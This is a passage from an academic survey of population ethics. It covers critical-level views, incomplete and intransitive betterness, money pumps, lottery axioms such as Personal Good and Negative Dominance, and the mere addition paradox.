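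Broome's argument for vagueness over incompleteness starts from the edges of the neutral range, which are presumably vague. Suppose that 20 is definitely in the range, but it is indeterminate whether 30 is in it or above it. Then it is indeterminate whether (50, 30) is better than (50). But (50) is definitely not better than (50, 30), because it is not even better than (50, 20). Broome holds that this combination is impossible, because if it is indeterminate whether x is better than y, it must also be indeterminate whether y is better than x. He concludes that no level is definitely in the range.

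Erik Carlson has a counterexample, which Rabinowicz retells. Two philosophers are equally good in every respect except that one is more eloquent, and it is indeterminate whether eloquence counts towards being a good philosopher. It is then indeterminate whether the eloquent one is better, but the other is definitely not better. Broome acknowledged the force of the example in a late footnote to *Weighing Lives*. A neutral range can therefore have vague edges and still contain levels that definitely leave histories unranked.

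### Neither good, bad nor neutral

Gustafsson accepts that adding a person in the range is neither good nor bad, but denies that it is therefore neutral. He puts it in the fourth category, "undistinguished". Something neutral leaves the value of a history unchanged, while something undistinguished changes that value without making the history better or worse.

We can picture this with two dimensions, goodness and undistinguishedness. One history is better than another only if its lead in goodness is larger than the difference in undistinguishedness. For the range [0, 30], we can give each life its utility minus 15 as goodness, and 15 units of undistinguishedness:

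| History | Goodness | Undistinguishedness |
|---|---|---|
| (50) | 35 | 15 |
| (50, 20) | 40 | 30 |
| (45, 20) | 35 | 30 |
| (29, 20) | 19 | 30 |

The first history differs from each of the others by 15 in undistinguishedness. It is better than the last because its goodness is higher by 16, which exceeds that difference. It is unranked against the other two, so the ordering is incomplete. Because the added life was never neutral, the absorbed loss is no longer surprising.

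Gustafsson suggests that the undistinguishedness comes from being alive at some time, which is an undistinguished part of every life. A very short life with a little happiness could then be undistinguished as a whole. A population with enough such lives can be incomparable with one of many very bad lives. Because of a printing error, the original paper called this "strange or repugnant", and a published correction restored the intended claim that it shouldn't seem so.

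Rabinowicz makes a related proposal that the neutral range consists of lives that are neither better nor worse *for the person living them* than never existing. Adding a life that is good for the person then always makes a history better. The proposal requires comparing a life with non-existence, which Blackorby and his coauthors reject. Rabinowicz returns to the idea in *Getting Personal* and finds that it has worrying implications for the theory he defended in 2009.

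## Do choices over time and under risk require every pair to be ranked?

Leaving pairs unranked may not capture the idea that adding a person is neutral, but some histories could still be unranked. Several arguments for completeness start from the fact that we have to choose, often in stages and almost always without knowing what will happen, rather than from our judgements about particular populations.

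### Choosing without a ranking

Rusonik and Gilboa point out that society will make decisions about future populations anyway. But choosing a history doesn't commit us to thinking it at least as good as the alternatives. With the critical band [0, 30], a couple might choose between (50) and (50, 20) by tossing a coin. They could reasonably still toss a coin if the first history improved to (51), so they need not think the original histories equally good.

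We might still need a complete ranking to make our choices consistent. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, ask whether any attractive ways of choosing a population size cannot be explained by an ordering. They return to the society that divides a fixed income equally among its members. A choice rule selects one or more population sizes for each possible income. An ordering explains the rule if, at every income, the rule selects exactly the available options that the ordering ranks highest.

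They prove that, if a rule never wastes income, some ordering explains it if and only if it satisfies *zero consistency*. Zero consistency requires a rule that permits an empty world at some income to select only the empty world at every lower income.

The condition is weak because choices at different incomes rarely conflict. An option that uses up all the income at one level is never available at a lower one. For example, six people can have 4 units each when income is 24, but not when it is 23. Even a rule that selects a population of three when income is an even whole number, and nine otherwise, fits an ordering. We could rank options by total income and break ties in favour of whatever the rule selects. Since such orderings are easy to find, finding one that fits someone's choices is only weak evidence that the person has a complete view of which histories are better.

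The empty world is an exception because it is available at every income. Suppose again that someone with income I has a utility of 1 − 1/I and the critical band is [1/4, 3/4], including for the empty population. One person has a utility of 1/2 with 2 units of income and 2/3 with 3 units. Both levels are in the band, so both one-person histories are unranked against the empty one. A chooser who permits either the empty history or the one-person history at both incomes violates zero consistency. Any ordering that explained these choices would rank both one-person histories as equal to the empty one, and therefore to each other, although the person is better off with 3 units.

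These choices show that the chooser has no complete ranking, but they don't show that the chooser has made a mistake.

At other times, we can't tell from choices whether options are equally good or unranked. If we treat population size as continuous, the band [1/4, 3/4] permits any size from one-eighth to three-eighths of the income, so doubling the income doubles the permitted sizes. Blackorby and colleagues prove that choices that scale in this way fit some form of critical-level generalized utilitarianism, as long as they satisfy zero consistency, never waste income, select an interval of sizes and sometimes select a positive one. An ordering of this kind permits the same choices as the critical band. With 24 units, both permit all the sizes from three to nine, but the ordering makes them equally good, whereas the band leaves them unranked.

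### Choosing in stages

Unranked pairs cause more trouble when one choice leads to another. Blackorby and colleagues give a three-option example from the economist Peter Hammond, which we can adapt to a decision about having a child. A parent has a utility of 50 and can give up 5 units to prepare for a child, perhaps by moving to a larger home. After preparing, the parent decides whether to have the child, who would have a utility of 20.

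| History | What happens | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| x | The parent doesn't prepare | (50) |
| y | The parent prepares and has the child | (45, 20) |
| z | The parent prepares but has no child | (45) |

With the band [0, 30], x is better than z, while y is unranked against both. At the first stage, the parent may prepare, because this can lead to y, and no available history is better than y. At the second stage, only y and z remain. They are unranked, so the parent may choose z, and will then have given up 5 units without gaining anything.

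A complete and transitive ranking prevents this. If y is better than z, a parent who prepares will have the child. If z is at least as good as y, then x is better than y, because x is better than z and the ranking is transitive. In that case the parent won't prepare.

Someone with a critical band can get the same protection by choosing one level from the band and sticking to it. At a critical level of 10, x, y and z have values of 40, 45 and 35, so the parent prepares and has the child. At a level of 25, the values are 25, 15 and 20, so the parent doesn't prepare. History z is never best, because its value is always 5 less than x's. The parent can end up with z only by switching levels, for instance by using 10 at the first stage and 25 at the second.

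A society that sticks to one level inside the band never chooses a history that is worse than another available one. But it may also exclude some undominated histories, such as (99, 99, 99) in the earlier choice between that history, (140, 140) and (80, 80, 80, 80). Under Blackorby and colleagues' reply to Hammond, every undominated option therefore remains open only if each is best at some level. They prove that each always is when a society divides a fixed income equally and the transformation g gives no extra weight to the better off.

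### The money pump for unranked pairs

A *money pump* is a series of choices in which someone pays for something they could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices they would face. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson examines whether such cases show that rational preferences must satisfy the standard axioms of decision theory, including completeness.

Hammond's example becomes a money pump if the parent starts with (50), exchanges it for (45, 20), and then exchanges that for (45). Neither exchange leads to a worse history than the one given up, but together they leave the parent 5 units worse off.

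The main answer to the money-pump argument is that the parent can adopt a policy of never choosing a history worse than one they have already turned down. A parent who has turned down (50) will then refuse (45). The argument rules out this policy by assuming that what we may choose at each stage depends only on the options that remain. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that money-pump arguments depend on an assumption that is probably false. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* formally proves that an agent with incomplete preferences need not follow a plan worse than another available one.

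The policy does not give the parent a complete ranking. A parent who has prepared must now choose (45, 20) over (45), but only because they turned down (50). Another parent, who lost 5 units in an accident and never had the option of (50), may choose either history. A drawback of the policy is that two people with the same remaining options may have to choose differently because of their pasts, whereas someone with a complete ranking can ignore the options that are gone.

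The pump also shows only that the parent is *permitted* to make a series of choices that ends badly. To show that the parent is required to choose badly, Gustafsson relies on a principle of caution, under which we should avoid a later choice that could leave us worse off and couldn't leave us better off. In our example, preparing could lead to (45), which is worse than (50), and couldn't lead to anything better than (50), so the parent should not prepare. But the parent controls the later choice and can decline (45). Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, accept that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

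### Lotteries over populations

Most policies that affect population size have uncertain results. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2023), in *Population ethics under risk*, give the example of climate policy, which will probably affect how many people live, but we don't know by how much. To evaluate such policies, we need to rank *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to a finite number of possible histories.

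*Expected critical-level generalized utilitarianism* multiplies the value of each possible history by its probability and adds up the results. The value of a lottery p is

Σ p(u) × {[g(u₁) − g(α)] + … + [g(uₙ) − g(α)]},

where p(u) is the probability of the history with utilities u. For example, if g leaves utilities unchanged and α is 3, an even chance of (10, 10) or (7, 7, 7) has a value of (14 + 12)/2 = 13, so it is better than (7, 7, 7) for certain.

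The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that conditions on how to rank lotteries can determine how to combine people's utilities. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2003) extended this approach to populations of different sizes. Lederman and colleagues study what happens when some pairs are also allowed to be unranked.

They start with *expected multi-utility*, the rule that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected value is at least as high under every value function in some set. The rule follows from reflexivity, transitivity and three conditions on lotteries. The most important is *independence*, under which mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes how the two rank. The other two conditions exclude both sudden jumps in the ranking as probabilities change and differences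 in value too large for any probability to offset.

A further axiom, *Personal Good*, connects the ranking to the prospects of individuals. It applies only when every possible person has the same probability of existing in both lotteries:

- If everyone also has the same chances of each level of utility, the lotteries are equally good.
- If some people have better chances in the first lottery, and everyone else has the same chances in both, the first is better.

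"Better chances" here means *stochastic dominance*. The person has at least as high a probability of reaching every level of utility, and a higher probability of reaching at least one. The axiom doesn't require us to compare existence with non-existence, because it applies only to lotteries that leave everyone's chance of existing unchanged.

Personal Good still has strong consequences. Consider two lotteries that depend on a fair coin:

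| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Ann at 10 | Bea at 2, Cal at 4 |
| Second lottery | Ann at 10, Cal at 4 | Bea at 2 |

Each person has an even chance of existing, at the same utility in both lotteries, so the lotteries must be equally good. But the expected average utility is 6.5 in the first and 4.5 in the second, so average utilitarianism violates Personal Good. For any value function W in the set, we must have

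W(10) + W(2, 4) = W(10, 4) + W(2).

Adding Cal therefore changes the value by the same amount whether the other person is Ann or Bea. This leads to existence independence without a direct assumption that we may ignore unaffected people.

### From many critical levels to one

Lederman and colleagues' first theorem assumes strong Pareto, continuity and anonymity for histories that are certain, and completeness for histories containing the same people. Given these assumptions, a ranking of lotteries satisfies expected multi-utility and Personal Good if and only if there is a single function g and a set S of critical levels such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when the expected value of

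[g(u₁) − c] + … + [g(uₙ) − c]

is at least as high for every c in S. Here c is on the transformed scale, so it corresponds to g(α) in the earlier formula. All the value functions share the same g, and they can disagree only about the critical level.

The set S might contain every number, which would leave all histories with different numbers of people unranked. Lederman and colleagues think this is implausible. Suppose there is an even chance that one person will exist and an even chance that two will, all at utility 1. Raising everyone to 2 is an improvement. But if S contains every number, raising everyone to 2 is no longer an improvement when it also makes the larger population more likely by one in a billion. If adding someone with a good enough life makes at least one history no worse, and adding someone with a bad enough life makes at least one no better, then S is bounded, and there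 is either a single critical level or a critical band.

The second theorem adds *Negative Dominance*, which Lederman introduced in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). This condition implies that lottery p isn't better than lottery q if no possible outcome of p is at least as good as any possible outcome of q. With it, S contains only one critical level, and the ranking is complete. The theorem no longer needs to assume completeness for histories containing the same people.

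We can see how the conditions conflict by comparing an even chance of three people or one with two people for certain, all at utility 20:

| | Ann | Bea | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery, heads | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| First lottery, tails | 20 | never exists | never exists |
| Second lottery, heads | 20 | 20 | never exists |
| Second lottery, tails | 20 | never exists | 20 |

In each lottery, Ann is certain to exist, and Bea and Cal each have an even chance of existing. By Personal Good, the lotteries are equally good. If Ann's welfare on heads in the second lottery were 21 instead of 20, her prospects would be better and nobody else's would change, so the second lottery would be better than the first.

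With a critical band of [0, 30], we get these values:

| | Value at c = 0 | Value at c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery, heads: (20, 20, 20) | 60 | −30 |
| First lottery, tails: (20) | 20 | −10 |
| First lottery, expected value | 40 | −20 |
| Second lottery, heads: (21, 20) | 41 | −19 |
| Second lottery, tails: (20, 20) | 40 | −20 |
| Second lottery, expected value | 40.5 | −19.5 |

The second lottery's expected value is higher by 0.5 at every level in the band, including both ends. But neither of its possible outcomes is ranked against either outcome of the first lottery. Negative Dominance therefore implies that the second lottery isn't better, which contradicts Personal Good. The same conflict arises for any band that contains more than one level, if we choose utilities inside it and a small enough improvement.

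### Why populations of the same size are affected too

The argument doesn't depend on adding or removing people. Consider again the ranking that requires both a higher total and a higher sum of square roots, which leaves (16, 4) and (9.5, 9.5) unranked. Take two pairs of people and toss a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | First pair (16, 4), second pair (9.5, 9.5) | First pair (9.5, 9.5), second pair (16, 4) |
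| Second lottery | First pair (16.1, 4), second pair (16, 4) | Both pairs (9.5, 9.5) |

Personal Good implies that the second lottery is better, because one person has an even chance of 16.1 instead of 16 and everyone else has the same chances in both. The first lottery always gives a total of 39 and a sum of square roots of about 12.16. The second gives 40.1 and 12.01 on heads, and 38 and 12.33 on tails. Each outcome of the second lottery is higher on one measure and lower on the other than any outcome of the first, so Negative Dominance implies that the second lottery isn't better.

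If we accept both conditions, we therefore can't leave histories unranked because we are unsure how much priority to give the worse off.

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) extends the argument to individual lives. Suppose that neither an artist's life nor a banker's life would be better for a person, and that a small improvement to either wouldn't change this. Replacing (16, 4) and (9.5, 9.5) in the example with these two lives gives the same contradiction. The argument doesn't require independence or the rest of expected multi-utility. It needs little more than the two conditions and the assumption that slightly improving or worsening someone's life can leave the histories unranked. Lederman's earlier paper develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence, but weakening independence doesn't let us keep a critical band if we also accept Personal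 Good.

A complete ranking of histories also lets us rank many lotteries. Suppose we compare a fair coin toss that gives Ann 10 on heads and 2 on tails with a lottery that gives her 5 either way. By anonymity, we can replace Ann with Bea on tails in both lotteries. By Personal Good, we can then move Bea's life to heads. The first lottery becomes an even chance of (10, 2) or nobody, and the second an even chance of (5, 5) or nobody. The lotteries therefore rank in the same way as (10, 2) and (5, 5). Tarsney and colleagues prove a general version of this result for lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities.

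### Is Negative Dominance true?

Negative Dominance is plausible because it is hard to see what could make a lottery better than an alternative if none of its outcomes is as good as any of the alternative's. The lottery can't offer a chance of something better, and it can't improve our chance of getting something at least as good as the alternative's worst outcome.

The condition also avoids a problem with a stronger principle that compares lotteries state by state. Suppose the first lottery gives (50) on heads and (50, 20) on tails, while the second gives (51, 20) on heads and (51) on tails. The second lottery is surely better, because it gives the same chances of the same histories with one person's welfare raised from 50 to 51. But with the band [0, 30], the outcomes are unranked whichever way the coin lands, so the stronger principle implies that the second lottery isn't better. Negative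 Dominance allows it to be better because (51), a possible outcome of the second lottery, is better than (50), a possible outcome of the first.

Francis and Gustafsson nonetheless reject Negative Dominance, which they call an "overall-ranking fetish". Their example is a choice between two job offers. One pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation. The other gives an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values each extra dollar equally and each extra day equally has reason to prefer the first offer, because it gives more money and more vacation than the second does on average. But they may have no preference between the first offer and either possible result of the second, and then preferring the first offer violates Negative Dominance.

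The same explanation works for our three people. Comparing (21, 20) with (20, 20, 20) is difficult because (20, 20, 20) has one more person, and comparing it with (20) is difficult because (20) has one fewer. Both lotteries have two people on average, so these differences cancel, leaving only Ann's chance of a better life. Negative Dominance does not reflect this because it depends only on how complete histories rank against each other, not on why they are unranked. If the reasons for and against an extra life can cancel in this way, the condition is too strong.

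If we give it up, we must say before the coin toss that the second lottery is better, while knowing that its outcome won't be better than anything the first could have produced. Several philosophers who defend incompleteness think we may defer to our better-informed future selves, who would have no preference here. Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference isn't reliable in general. If one bet pays a prize on heads and another pays the same prize on tails, we should be indifferent between them before the toss, even though we know we will prefer one afterwards.

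Tarsney and colleagues suggest a weaker condition that keeps some of the original's appeal. One lottery can be better than another only if, on every acceptable way of completing the ranking, at least one of its outcomes is better than some outcome of the other. In our example, (21, 20) is better than (20) at any critical level below 21, and better than (20, 20, 20) at any level above 19. At least one of these is true at every level in the band, so the condition allows the second lottery to be better. This reply suits people who think that unranked pairs reflect indeterminacy about the correct ordering. On Broome's theory, the ordering is complete but its critical level is vague, so it is determinate that some outcome is better, although it may be indeterminate which.

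We could instead reject Personal Good. Egalitarians may do so because the axiom considers each person's chances separately. It ranks a lottery in which a coin toss decides which of two people gets 1.01 and which gets 0 above one in which both get 1 on heads and 0 on tails, although only the second guarantees equality. But this objection isn't enough to defend the critical band. Instead of raising Ann to 21 in the second lottery, we can lower her to 19 in the first if the coin lands tails. The first lottery then results in (20, 20, 20) or (19), and the second in (20, 20). The conflict remains even though everyone in each history is equally well off.

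A stronger reason for doubt is that the two conditions can conflict even when every pair of histories is ranked. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery with infinitely many possible outcomes. In the first outcome, one person exists at −1. In the second, that person exists at 1 and two others at −1. In the third, those three exist at 1 and four others at −1, and so on. The total is −1 in every outcome, but the probabilities give each person, if they exist, a two-thirds chance of being at 1. Reversing every sign produces a second lottery, in which the total is always 1 but each person's chance of being at 1, if they exist, is one-third. Personal Good favours the first lottery, while total utilitarianism and Negative Dominance together imply that it can't be better. So if total utilitarianism is true, at least one of the two conditions has exceptions, and a defender of unranked pairs can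 ask why there should be none in finite cases.

Tarsney and colleagues also acknowledge that it seems backwards to use principles about lotteries to decide whether an artist's life is better than a banker's. If the goodness of lotteries depends on the goodness of their outcomes, we should first ask whether the outcomes are comparable. Good independent reasons for leaving two histories unranked would then count against Personal Good or Negative Dominance, even if we couldn't tell which principle was false.

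## Why is betterness assumed to be transitive?

In theories that leave some histories unranked, "better than" is still transitive. Some philosophers think we should give up transitivity instead of completeness, because several attractive judgements about populations form a cycle.

### The mere addition paradox

Compare three histories in which every life is worth living:

| History | People and utilities | Total | Average |
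|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 50 | 500 | 50 |
| A+ | 10 people at 51 and 1,000 at 1 | 1,510 | 1.5 |
| C | 1,010 people at 2 | 2,020 | 2 |

Parfit's *mere addition paradox* is that A+ seems better than A, C seems better than A+, and A seems better than C. *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (Arrhenius 2022) gives a principle for each judgement:

- *Dominance Addition*: if two populations are the same size and everyone in the second is better off than everyone in the first, then the second is better than the first, even with any number of extra lives worth living added to it. This puts A+ above A.
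- *Non-Anti-Egalitarianism*: a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average. This puts C above A+.
- *Quality*: at least one perfectly equal population with very high utility is better than any population with very low positive utility, however large. If A is such a population, it is better than C.

By transitivity, the first two judgements make C better than A, which contradicts the third. Different numbers don't help, because for any population of excellent lives we can find a large enough A+ and C. Every transitive ranking must therefore reject at least one of the principles:

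| Ranking | Value of A | Value of A+ | Value of C | Principle rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 500 | 1,510 | 2,020 | Quality |
| Average utilitarianism | 50 | 1.5 | 2 | Dominance Addition |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, level 10 | 400 | −8,590 | −8,080 | Dominance Addition |
| Sider's ranking, k = 0.9 | 326 | 336 | 20 | Non-Anti-Egalitarianism |

Sider's ranking gives the happiest people the most weight, so it avoids the contradiction only by favouring inequality. Rejecting Dominance Addition also has a drawback. Average and critical-level utilitarianism both rank A+ last, even though the first ten people are better off in A+ and the other thousand have lives worth living.

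Temkin (1987), in *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox*, explored another response. If betterness is not transitive, we can accept all three judgements without contradicting ourselves.

### Is transitivity part of the meaning of "better"?

Broome treats transitivity as a matter of logic, which would make "better" like "heavier" or "taller". Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) discuss the general pattern: for any adjective that comes in degrees, if x is more F than y and y is more F than z, then x is more F than z. Their evidence comes from how we talk. For example, it sounds wrong, in much the same way as a contradiction, to say that the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but the soup isn't better than the dessert.

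Betterness is transitive if "x is better than y" means that x has more goodness than y, and the amount of goodness in a history is a fact about that history alone. In that case, if C has more goodness than A+, and A+ has more than A, then C has more than A.

In a review of Temkin's book *Rethinking the Good*, Kraut doubts that transitivity is as secure as the rule that two things can't each be better than the other. When we compare only two things, we use the same standards whichever we name first. When we compare three, different standards might matter for different pairs. Kraut imagines a league of three baseball teams. The first always beats the second through better pitching, the second always beats the third through better batting, and the third always beats the first through better use of statistics. Each team seems better than the one it beats.

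A defender of transitivity can reply that "always beats" is a different relation from "is a better team than". In this league, each team has the same number of wins, so we could call them equally good.

Even if the argument from language shows that cyclic judgements cannot be about betterness, people who find all three judgements about A, A+ and C compelling still have to decide which history to prefer.

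### Does a history's value depend on the comparison?

Temkin rejects the assumption that how good a history is depends on that history alone. On the *essentially comparative view*, which factors matter, or how much they matter, can depend on the alternatives we compare. Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts* discusses how Temkin applies this view to equality. On this account, inequality is not objectionable if it results merely from adding people whose lives are worth living and who affect nobody else.

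In our example, the gap between 51 and 1 would count against A+ when we compare it with C, if the same 1,010 people live in both, but not when we compare it with A, because the gap arises from adding the thousand people. How bad the inequality in A+ is would therefore depend on which history we compare it with.

Critics reply that an inequality should count the same in every comparison. If the inequality in A+ is bad, it is a reason to rank A+ below A as well as below C, even though A+ is worse for nobody. We may likewise judge a history worse because it contains discrimination, even if the victims would not otherwise have existed. If the inequality is not bad, perhaps because the two groups never meet, it gives us no reason to prefer C to A+. Equality alone therefore doesn't produce a cycle. But the paradox remains, because C also has higher total welfare than A+.

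On another essentially comparative view, one history is better than another when it is better for someone who exists in both and worse for nobody who does. A person's well-being then matters in some comparisons and not in others. We have already seen that this rule can rank three histories in a circle, with a single person deciding each comparison.

We might hope to avoid cycles by applying the rule only when nearly everyone benefits. Sakamoto (2025), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, proves that this doesn't work. Suppose we rank one history above another only if all but one of the possible people are better off in it, and the remaining person is either no worse off or missing from at least one of the histories. With three possible people, we still get a cycle:

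| History | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | never exists |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | never exists | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | never exists | 4 | 2 |

Each history is better than the next for two people, and the third person exists in only one of the two histories. The sixth is better than the first in the same way, which completes a cycle. But histories 1, 3 and 5 contain the same utilities in a different order, so anonymity implies that they are equally good. They differ only in who has which life, which makes it hard to see the cycle as a discovery about betterness.

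### Could the ranking depend on what is available?

Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that essentially comparative value does not by itself imply intransitivity. If the value of a history depends on the alternatives, we should state which alternatives are available. Temkin's judgements about mere addition then involve three different sets:

| Available histories | Judgement |
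|---|---|
| A and A+ | A+ is better |
| A+ and C | C is better |
| A and C | A is better |

None of these judgements determines how to rank the histories when all three are available. That ranking could be transitive, with A best, C second and A+ last. Handfield thinks transitivity matters within each set of options because it guarantees that at least one option is not worse than any other.

This proposal also has the drawback that we couldn't assume a judgement about two histories still holds when a third becomes available. If A is best when all three are available, for example, adding C to the options reverses the ranking of A and A+. The formal framework rules out such reversals because it uses the same ordering whatever options are available.

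Handfield also argues that if histories have no degree of goodness of their own, betterness must be either intransitive or incomplete. A complete and transitive ranking of a finite set would let us assign each history a number that would act like a degree of goodness. Handfield thinks incompleteness is easier to accept. Many people already believe that some things are incomparable, whereas intransitive betterness is highly unorthodox.

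### Can fixed scores produce a cycle?

Transitivity follows from three claims: a history is better if its value is higher, its value is the same in every comparison, and values can be ranked like numbers on a line. Temkin questions the second claim, but *Sources of transitivity* (Muñoz 2022) shows that betterness can be cyclic even if the second is true, as long as the third is given up.

The classic example comes from the Marquis de Condorcet's work on voting. Suppose we give each history three scores, one for each person's utility, and rank one history above another if most people are better off in it:

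| History | Ann | Bea | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Ann and Bea are better off in x than in y, so x is better than y. Ann and Cal are better off in y than in z, so y is better than z. But Bea and Cal are better off in z than in x, so z is better than x. The nine welfare scores, one for each person in each outcome, are the same whichever two outcomes are compared.

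Majority rule is a poor test of betterness because it ignores how much people gain or lose. Raising Ann's utility in x to a million wouldn't change any of the rankings. Muñoz therefore suggests a more plausible rule for populations of equally well-off people. If the averages are very different, the population with the higher average is better. Otherwise, the one with the higher total is better. Here is a smaller version of Muñoz's example, in which averages are very different if they are at least 99 apart:

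| History | People | Average utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| L | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| M | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |

M is better than L, and L is better than K, because they have higher totals. But K is better than M because its average is 99 higher. This ranking fits two common views, that adding people can make up for a modest fall in well-being and that no number of people can make up for a huge one.

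The rule has an awkward boundary. If everyone in M has 1.01 instead of 1, the averages are only 98.99 apart, so M becomes better than K. A slight gain in each life then makes up for a difference that no number of lives at 1 could make up for.

Muñoz's argument is a good reply to the claim that transitivity follows simply from assigning each history a fixed value. It doesn't show that betterness is intransitive, because we still need a reason to combine several scores in a way that produces cycles.

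### From agony to mild pain

The most influential examples of alleged intransitivity concern pain rather than population. In *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than*, Rachels (1998) acknowledges the great appeal of transitivity but argues against it. One series of experiences, which Carlson quotes in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, starts with a year of excruciating agony, followed by 100 years of slightly less intense pain, then 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than that, and so on. The twenty-sixth experience is 10⁵⁰ years of very mild pain.

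Each experience seems worse than the one before, because it lasts a hundred times as long and is only slightly less intense. But the first seems worse than the last. If betterness is transitive, at least one of these judgements is false.

*Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste* (Temkin 2014) reports two questions that Temkin has asked thousands of people. The first is whether a pain is better or worse than a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. The second is whether, in a very long life, two years of torture would be better or worse than one extra mosquito bite a month. Temkin estimates that over 95% prefer the shorter pain and the extra mosquito bites. A series of comparisons like the first leads from the torture to the mosquito bites, so these answers conflict if betterness is transitive.

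Kraut agrees with Temkin that this differs from the old puzzle about baldness, in which removing one hair never seems to make a person bald, although removing all of them does. Here, besides the reduction in intensity seeming too small to notice, each experience lasts much longer than the one before, which gives us a positive reason to think it is worse.

*Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity of 'better than'* (Voorhoeve, 2008) gives another reason to distrust these intuitions by attributing them partly to a mental shortcut called *similarity-based decision-making*. When two options are similar in one respect, people tend to ignore it and decide based on another. Neighbouring pains are similar in intensity, so we compare only their durations, and the small differences in intensity we ignore add up to the difference between agony and mild discomfort.

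Another explanation is that our feelings don't grow in proportion to large numbers. We can't be a thousand times as horrified by a billion years of pain as by a million. If this makes us underestimate how bad very long pains are, it may also make us underestimate the value of very large populations. We would then have a reason to doubt Quality, the principle that ranks A above C, rather than transitivity.

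Cyclic judgements also cause problems when we combine the experiences. Suppose someone must endure all twenty-six, and we replace each with the next in the series and the last with the first. If we trust the intuitions, every replacement is for the worse, but the person ends up with the same twenty-six experiences. If making every part worse makes the whole worse, the collection is worse than itself, so anyone who accepts the cycle must reject that principle.

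Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, derives a further consequence by combining good and bad experiences. In a simple version, we add the same pleasure to every pain in the series. Suppose this makes the last combination good overall, but not the first. Then somewhere in the series, a combination that isn't good comes just before one that is. By the original intuition about neighbouring pains, the good one is worse. Nebel thinks something good can't be worse than something that isn't good, and concludes that we should reject the original arguments.

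Temkin once concluded that betterness is not transitive, but later called this too strong. He argues that three claims conflict: that betterness is transitive, that many more people or years can outweigh a small difference in quality, and that they can't always outweigh a large one. Temkin thinks giving up any of these would be deeply implausible, though at least one must go. In *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), Kagan agrees that the claims conflict but, apart from one troubling example involving infinity, finds little reason in Temkin's cases to give up transitivity rather than one of the others.

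### Trading in a circle

Someone with cyclic preferences seems open to exploitation. Suppose a planner accepts all three judgements about A, A+ and C, and that each change of plan lowers everyone's utility by 0.001. The planner starts with A and makes three changes:

1. The planner switches to A+, where ten people now have 50.999 and a thousand have 0.999. This is better than A.
2. The planner switches to C, where everyone has 1.998, because equality and a higher average make it better than A+.
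3. The planner switches back to A, where ten people have 49.997, because their lives are so much better than the lives in C.

Each change seems an improvement, but everyone ends up 0.003 worse off than under the original plan. This is a stronger money pump than the one against incomplete preferences, in which the parent could refuse each exchange without choosing a worse history.

A planner who looks ahead can sometimes avoid this. Suppose there are at most three changes, and refusing one ends the series. The planner can foresee that switching to C will lead back to A with three costs, which is worse than A+ with one. The planner therefore stops at A+, which is better than the original plan. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson nonetheless concludes that the case for transitivity is compelling.

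According to the money pump argument, people with cyclic preferences are open to exploitation and therefore irrational. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that philosophers dispute both steps. The classic argument also covers only cycles of strict preference, so it doesn't apply if x and y are equally good, y and z are equally good, and x is better than z. Mongin discusses an extension by Gustafsson that replaces such options with lotteries, but it needs a further principle about choice under risk.

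Cycles cause trouble even without a series of trades. Temkin notes that we often choose among several options by comparing two, discarding the worse one, and comparing the winner with the next. With A, A+ and C, the result depends on where we start:

| First comparison | Winner | Second comparison | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A+ | A+ | A+ and C | C |
| A+ and C | C | C and A | A |
| A and C | A | A and A+ | A+ |

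If an action is right only when its outcome is at least as good as every alternative, then every choice among the three is wrong. One response is that this is a genuine moral dilemma, which we should try to avoid getting into. Arrhenius rejects this because a plausible morality should always leave us some way to avoid acting wrongly. We could instead say that none of the choices is right or wrong, but then we get no guidance.

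These problems are a good reason to want a transitive ranking for making decisions. Whether they show that betterness itself is transitive depends on how closely goodness and choice are connected. Someone who thinks the facts about value can leave us with no acceptable choice will not find the money pump argument decisive.

### What the framework loses

Much of the formal framework relies on inferring one comparison from others. Without transitivity, we can no longer rank populations of different sizes by adding people to the smaller one in ways that leave it equally good until the sizes match, or by replacing each population with an equally good one in which everyone has the same utility.

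A value function cannot represent a cyclic ranking either, because no numbers can put A+ above A, C above A+, and A above C. The proofs that derive the adding up of utilities from independence also fail, because they need a value function.

Without transitivity, the proof of the welfarism theorem also fails, so two pairs of histories can have identical utilities but be ranked differently. Strong Pareto, anonymity and existence independence can still hold separately, but we can no longer combine them to derive new rankings.

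### Could a weaker condition be enough?

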